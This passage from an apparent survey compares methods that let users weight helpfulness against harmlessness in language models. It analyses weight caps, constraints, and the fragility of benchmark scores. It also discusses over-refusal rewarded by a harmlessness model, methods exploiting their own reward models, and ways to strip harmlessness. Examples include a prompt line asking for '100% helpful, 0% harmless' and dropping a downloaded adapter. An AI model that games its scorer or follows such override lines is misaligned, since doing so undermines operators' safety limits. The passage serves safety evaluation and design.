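where u is the weight on helpfulness. A cap of 0.6 fails once H exceeds about 11.3. At a cap of 0.1, the refusal scores 9 and beats B, so C has to beat the refusal instead, and the cap fails once H exceeds 90. No positive cap rules out C unless something else limits how high the helpfulness score can go. A cap on weights therefore doesn't bound harm. It sets an exchange rate, and a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for any amount of harm.

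The same cap also has different effects with different reward models. Doubling every helpfulness score doesn't change the answers, but it moves B to (12, 8) and C to (20, 0), and C then wins from a weight of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from their own reward models differed in scale from those of the public ones by a factor of 5, so they multiplied the outputs by 5. An operator who replaced a reward model without rescaling the new one's scores to match would have to choose the cap again.

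Even with a well-chosen cap, the model can still often write C if the KL penalty is strong. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability. At the cap of 0.6, with β = 1, the exact solution gives B 66% of the time but still gives C 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, C falls to 0.03%. A stronger penalty helps only if the starting model is already unlikely to write C. Zhong and colleagues avoided safety-trained starting models because they are hard to steer. That would be useful in a product, but it would give the user a narrower range of behaviour to choose from.

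### Testing and restricting the settings on offer

Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where needed. This deals with the problem of scale because the test evaluates the model's answers rather than the preference weights.

Tests have to cover more than the extreme weights. Panacea listed ways to steal a car at a helpfulness weight of 0.25, and LambdaMix gave its least harmless answer about marketing at equal weights. Mean scores are not enough either, since a few very harmful answers barely move an average. Even if a setting produced no harmful answer to any of the 1,354 prompts in LambdaMix's test set, the true rate of harmful answers on similar prompts could be as high as about 1 in 450, at 95% confidence. People deliberately looking for harmful answers will also write prompts unlike those in the test set.

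An operator can replace the continuous control with a few tested settings. With LambdaMix, a user who receives only the merged model for a fixed w has no separate harmlessness adapter to turn down. This gives up much of the method's flexibility, but a choice between three tested models may be enough for many applications.

### Constraining harm directly

Another approach takes harmlessness out of the trade-off and makes it a requirement. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. In the terms used here, the problem is

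$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_2(x,y)\big] \ge d$$

where r₁ is helpfulness, r₂ is harmlessness and d is the lowest acceptable average. Safe RLHF expresses the limit as a maximum cost, which amounts to the same thing. Training adds a multiplier μ and works on

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(x,y)\big] + \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_2(x,y)\big] - d\big)$$

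The multiplier μ rises while the model is too harmful and falls when the model is more harmless than the limit requires. For any fixed μ, the objective is a weighted sum with w = (1/(1 + μ), μ/(1 + μ)). A constraint therefore works like a weight that adjusts until the model meets the limit.

For the same three answers, suppose the required average is d = 7 and there is no KL penalty. If C scores 10 for helpfulness, μ settles at 0.5, which corresponds to w = (0.67, 0.33). If C scores 20, μ settles at 1.75, which corresponds to w = (0.36, 0.64). The weight on harmlessness rises to offset C's higher helpfulness score, whereas with a fixed cap C would have won every time.

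The constraint still allows some harm because it applies to the average. Under both sets of weights, B and C tie, and the best policy that meets the limit gives B seven times out of eight and C the eighth time. This policy averages exactly 7 for harmlessness and is more helpful than always giving B. Across prompts, very safe answers to ordinary questions can likewise offset dangerous answers to a few others.

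A limit on each answer would rule out C completely, however helpful it was. An operator could enforce one by scoring every response and replacing those that fall below the limit. The score would need a meaningful threshold, which comparisons alone don't provide because they leave the zero point arbitrary. BeaverTails' safe-or-unsafe labels could supply one. Either kind of limit also depends on how accurately the reward model measures harm. If the limit used the harmlessness model that rewarded refusing the yogurt question, it would push the language model towards the same refusals.

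An operator could combine a constraint with a preference vector by fixing the limit on harm and letting users set weights for the remaining objectives, such as helpfulness, conciseness and humour. In Panacea's three-objective example, the model would then still have to decline a dangerous request even if a user put all the weight on conciseness. None of the four papers behind these examples tests this combination.

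### Who controls the weight on harmlessness

Zhong and colleagues give deployers the responsibility for testing the model across preferences, strengthening regularization and limiting the extremely helpful version to certain users or occupations. They argue, for example, that chemists understand the hazards and need helpful answers, while children need a high weight on harmlessness. But their car-theft example shows that restricting only the most helpful setting would leave most of the problem in place.

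Karouzos and Aletras warn that users who lower the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful responses, and they too want limits set before deployment. The other two papers make no recommendation about limits. Lee and colleagues describe it as an advantage that any w a user specifies will work at deployment. Lin and colleagues, whose paper includes the insurance-fraud example, write that their work has many potential societal consequences but that none needs highlighting. None of the four papers describes a public service that lets users set these weights, so the recommendations remain untested.

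How well an operator can enforce a limit depends on where w enters the system. In Panacea and LambdaMix, w changes the parameters, so a user who can only send text to a hosted model cannot change w directly. PARM's operator likewise sets w in the reward model. In MAESTRO, w is a line of text, and a user could include a second line in their question, asking for "100% helpful, 0% harmless". Lee and colleagues don't test whether the model would follow the operator's line or the user's. None of these protections holds if the operator releases the parameters. For example, anyone who downloads LambdaMix's separate adapters can leave out the one for harmlessness.

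## How the methods compare and how far their scores can be trusted

For each of the seven methods, the table shows where w acts, what a developer trains, what an operator loads to answer a request, and what access the method needs to the main model, which writes the answers.

| Method | Where w acts | What is trained | Loaded at use | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Average of the experts' parameters | One expert per objective, separately | Main model with averaged parameters | Parameters |
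| Panacea | Two singular values in each adapted matrix | One adapter | Main model and adapter | Parameters |
| GenARM | Exponents on the reward models' probabilities | One ARM per objective, separately | Main model and every ARM | Next-token probabilities |
| PARM | Small middle matrix in the ARM's adapter | One ARM | Main model and one ARM | Next-token probabilities |
| UniARM | Scale and shift of the ARM's features | One ARM | Main model and one ARM | Next-token probabilities |
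| MAESTRO | Words in the prompt | One adapter | Main model and adapter | Parameters for training, text for steering |
| LambdaMix | Mixture of adapters | One adapter per objective, together | Main model and mixed adapters | Parameters |

GenARM, PARM and UniARM do not change the main model's parameters, so one trained ARM can guide several models that share a vocabulary. The other four methods need new training for each new main model.

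MAESTRO is the easiest to run for many users at once. Merging Panacea's or LambdaMix's adapter into the main model for speed fixes w for everyone using that copy. A merged MAESTRO model can still answer requests with different values of w at the same time, because w is specified in each prompt.

The papers count the models or parameter spaces each method needs in ways that favor their own methods. Lee and colleagues list Panacea as needing more than one model at inference, although it keeps only a pair of columns per matrix for each objective. *UniARM* counts one "parameter space" for UniARM and one per objective for PARM, although both methods had 6.29 million trained parameters in the three-objective experiment.

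### The straight line behind the adapters

Panacea, PARM, UniARM and LambdaMix use adapters of quite different designs. With two objectives, though, each layer's matrix follows the same formula in all four:

$$W(w) = W(0,1) + w_1 D, \qquad D = W(1,0) - W(0,1)$$

This holds because the preference weights sum to 1 and enter each adapter linearly. In UniARM, they enter through the shift and the scaling vector γ. The table below writes the values of γ at the two vertices as γ⁽¹⁾ and γ⁽²⁾. Rewarded Soups has the same form by construction.

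All five methods therefore move along a straight line in parameter space as w changes, or across a flat triangle with three objectives. They differ in the direction of the line and in which points on it they train:

| Method | D, apart from a scale factor | Highest rank of D | Where training takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, rank-8 adapters | **B**₁**A**₁ − **B**₂**A**₂ | 16 | The two ends |
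| Panacea | u₉v₉ᵀ − u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ | 2 | Random points, with extra draws at the ends |
| PARM | **B**₂(**Φ**₁ − **Φ**₂)**A**₂ | 4 | Random points |
| UniARM | diag(γ⁽¹⁾ − γ⁽²⁾)(**W**₀ + **B**₁**W**₁**A**₁) | Full | Random points |
| LambdaMix | **B**₁**A**₁ − **B**₂**A**₂ | 16 | Mostly the ends and the middle |

The line describes only the model's parameters. A language model stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps between them, so its answers can still change abruptly along the line.

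Rewarded Soups and LambdaMix have the same formula for D, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training. Karouzos and Aletras merged two separately trained rank-8 adapters, as Rewarded Soups does, and compared the result with LambdaMix. For helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume on all four models, by between 0.05 and 0.14. Across all three of their tasks, it did better in nine of ten combinations of task and model, with half as many training responses. This is the best evidence that training the middle of the line helps, though some of the lead may come from LambdaMix's larger starting values, since its adapters scored well even when w stayed fixed during training.

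### Why hypervolumes don't carry over between papers

The hypervolumes reported for helpfulness against harmlessness, 915 for Panacea, 113 for PARM and 0.87 for LambdaMix, can't be used to rank the methods. For LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras rescale an 18-point range of each score to 1 before measuring, which divides the area by 324. In the original units, 0.87 is about 283, measured from the reference point (−9, −9).

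Even the hypervolume of 283 can't be compared with PARM's 113. Hypervolume depends on a reference point, and neither Lin and colleagues nor the definition in *UniARM* gives its coordinates. The main models and test prompts also differ.

Lee and colleagues report setting the reference point for each objective at the lowest score any compared method received, minus a tenth of the range. A method's hypervolume therefore depends on which other methods are compared, and adding or removing one can change the ranking.

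Suppose one method produces the points (0, 10) and (10, 0), and another produces only (6, 6). With a reference point of (−1, −1), their hypervolumes are 21 and 49. Adding a third, worse method that scores (−5, −5) moves the reference point to (−6.5, −6.5). The hypervolumes of the first two methods become about 172 and 156, so the first now ranks above the second even though neither method's points have changed.

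Expressing hypervolume differences as percentages doesn't remove their dependence on the reference point. If one method's single point lies 3 units above the reference point on both axes and another's lies 2 units above, the first has 125% more hypervolume. If the reference point is moved 10 units down on both axes, the difference shrinks to 17%.

Percentage leads in mean inner product have the same weakness. Karouzos and Aletras, who call the measure "alignment", report 0.910 for LambdaMix and 0.878 for prompt conditioning on Qwen3.5-9B, a lead of 3.6%. In the original units, the scores are 7.37 and 6.81, a lead of 8.3%.

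### The same baseline with different scores

The repetition of PARM's main experiment in *UniARM* shows how much a published score can move:

| Method | HV, PARM paper | HV, UniARM paper | MIP, PARM paper | MIP, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |

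The hypervolumes agree to within 4%. Three of the four MIPs rise by about 0.2, but GenARM's rises by 0.98, which moves GenARM from last place on MIP to third. That rise is larger than UniARM's 0.83 lead over PARM.

The cause of the larger jump in GenARM's MIP is unknown. The most obvious possible cause is the limit on answer length, which is 1,024 tokens in PARM's paper and 512 in UniARM's. But a shorter limit would help GenARM most only if its answers were unusually long or got worse towards the end, and neither paper reports answer lengths. With Alpaca-65B as the main model, GenARM's MIP rises only from 1.81 to 1.99.

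Scores also vary randomly between training runs. Lee and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds, and on BeaverTails the standard deviation of a method's hypervolume ranged from 1% to 11% of its mean. The PARM, UniARM and LambdaMix papers don't report this variation. Variation of that size would make UniARM's 5.4% lead over PARM in the three-objective test hard to distinguish from chance, although the variation in that test may be smaller.

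The largest disagreement concerns Panacea and Rewarded Soups:

| Test | HV, Panacea | HV, Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea paper, Llama-1 | 915 | 517 |
| Panacea paper, Llama-2 | 840 | 519 |
| MAESTRO paper, Llama-2-7B | 7.72 | 8.79 |
| LambdaMix paper, Qwen3-4B | 0.633 | 0.737 |
| LambdaMix paper, Olmo 3 7B | 0.373 | 0.624 |
| LambdaMix paper, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| LambdaMix paper, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.707 | 0.748 |

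Panacea wins clearly in its own paper but loses every later test in the table. However, Zhong and colleagues' way of merging may have weakened Rewarded Soups, and Panacea barely trained in the LambdaMix tests. Lee and colleagues tuned their version of Panacea more, trying three learning rates. These results show how much a baseline's score depends on who sets it up, but they can't establish which method is better.

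Rewarded Soups is an unreliable common yardstick, even though it is the only one of the seven that every later paper in the group includes. The papers use experts trained with PPO, DPO or GDPO on different main models, so "62% better than Rewarded Soups" means something different in each paper.

### Prompts or adapters?

MAESTRO, which writes w in the prompt, beats Panacea's adapter, while LambdaMix, which uses adapters, beats a model given w in its prompt. Despite these opposite results, the two papers partly agree. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras also found that prompts beat Panacea on all four models. Across all their tasks, prompts had the higher hypervolume in seven of ten tests, but Panacea won both tests of rewriting comments to hide personal details.

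The open question is whether LambdaMix would beat MAESTRO, and neither paper tests the other's method. The prompt-conditioned model in the LambdaMix paper is a weak substitute for MAESTRO:

| | MAESTRO | Prompt conditioning in the LambdaMix paper |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in the prompt | Plain names, each with a description | Internal labels, no description |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
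| Passes over each batch of responses | 4 | 1 |
| Responses generated in training | About 34,000 | 32,000 |

The two models were trained on about the same number of responses, but MAESTRO's settings allow much larger changes to the model. Better settings might close the gap to LambdaMix, but they might also improve LambdaMix, which was trained at the same low learning rate. A fair test would use the same main model and rewards for both methods and tune each one separately.

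None of the seven papers compares ARM guidance with MAESTRO or LambdaMix. An operator who can train the main model therefore has no direct evidence on whether training it gives better trade-offs than guiding it with PARM or UniARM.

### Where the scores come from

A method can exploit errors in the reward model that trains it, so it matters whether the same model also marks its answers. For the seven methods, it often does:

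| Method | Source of the training signal | Scorer | Same models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Reward models | Reward models | Yes |
| Panacea, RLHF tests | Reward models | Reward models | Yes |
| GenARM | Labels in the dataset | GPT-4 | No |
| PARM | Labels for each objective | Public reward models | Unclear for two objectives, very likely for three |
| UniARM | Labels from public reward models | Public reward models | Yes |
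| MAESTRO | Reward models | Reward models, with a separate check | Yes, except in the check |
| LambdaMix | Reward models | Reward models | Very likely |

PARM's two-objective experiment could have used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels that come with PKU-SafeRLHF, but Lin and colleagues don't say whether it did. The other experiment adds humour as a third objective. HH-RLHF has no humour labels, so a model must have supplied them, and the only reward models the paper names are the three it also uses for scoring.

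Karouzos and Aletras state that they use the same scorer for training and evaluation in the rewriting task. They do not state this for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they cite the same family of reward models for training and evaluation there.

Overlap between the models used for training and scoring is less of a problem when every method learned from the same models, as in most of the MAESTRO and LambdaMix tests, than when one method learned from the scorer and the others learned from different labels. When the training models are shared, every method has the same chance to exploit the scorer's errors.

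The mathematics task in the LambdaMix paper uses a program instead of learned scorers to compare each numerical answer with the correct one and check whether the response follows instructions such as a word limit. LambdaMix still leads on all three Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, its hypervolume is 0.810, compared with 0.522 for prompt conditioning and 0.483 for Panacea. So its advantage doesn't depend entirely on flaws in reward models. However, an answer counts as correct only if the model puts it inside a particular tag, so some of the gain could come from learning the format.

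### Scoring with unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues checked for this kind of exploitation by rescoring the answers each method had already written for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO's front stayed outermost on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt and trains by imitation, collapsed on both, with a front well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

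The paper explains this by noting that Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so it depends on those models more than the other methods do. This explanation is plausible, but Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the original scorers.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner half of the check, because the original harmlessness model for HH-RLHF rewarded refusals of safe questions.

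These results make it less likely that MAESTRO won by exploiting its reward models. They appear only as plots, though, so readers cannot calculate how much of its lead remained. The check also replaces one automatic scorer with another, so it would miss any error that both share.

### MATO and steering without training

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model with written descriptions of the objectives and trains nothing, so it can't fit the model's parameters to a scorer. At each token, it runs the model with and without each description. A token that a description makes more likely earns a reward for that objective, equal to the logarithm of its probability with the description divided by its probability without it.

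MATO also adjusts the weights while the model writes. If Rₖ is the reward that objective k has collected so far, its current weight is

$$w_k^{*} = \frac{w_k\, e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

MATO gives more weight to objectives that have collected little reward, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to those the user requested. For example, with w = (0.8, 0.2) and τ = 2, the weights become about (0.60, 0.40) if helpfulness has collected a reward of 2 and harmlessness none. Because w is a starting point in MATO, a test such as MIP, which uses the requested weights throughout, may penalize the method for an intended correction.

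In the main test, each of 945 questions came with four preferences of equal weight, drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. These are the shares of answers that scored at least 3 on all four:

| Main model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 73% |
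| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 75% |

Writing the preferences in the prompt accounts for more than 80% of MATO's improvement on the two larger models, and roughly 40% and 55% on the two small ones. Steering on top of a prompt can also do worse than the prompt alone. Of four earlier decoding methods that Luo and colleagues tested, only OPAD beat the plain prompt on both 8-billion-parameter models.

This suggests that prompts become more competitive as models get better at following instructions. The LambdaMix results don't show the same trend, since its hypervolume lead over prompts was 0.045 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.098 on the 9-billion one and 0.059 on the 27-billion one. But the two tests measure different skills, because a model can meet four equally weighted preferences without knowing how 80% helpful differs from 60% helpful.

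Running MATO takes a lot of compute. With two objectives, it needs four sets of next-token probabilities for every token: one without preferences, one with both preferences and one with each preference alone.

### Human ratings and model size

The papers that introduced PARM, UniARM, MAESTRO and LambdaMix report no human ratings of the answers. In Liang and colleagues' study, which also included Rewarded Soups, human ratings differed in the same direction as the reward models' scores, which is some reason to trust those scores. But the same study also had a model that refused too often, which shows that a poor assistant can still score high on both objectives.

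Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Llama-2-7B, the main model in the MAESTRO tests, dates from 2023. Its answers were limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little room to be as thorough as MAESTRO's description of helpfulness requires. Karouzos and Aletras used newer models, including the largest one trained in the group, with 27 billion parameters. The ARM papers use models with 65 and 70 billion parameters, but only because they leave those models frozen.
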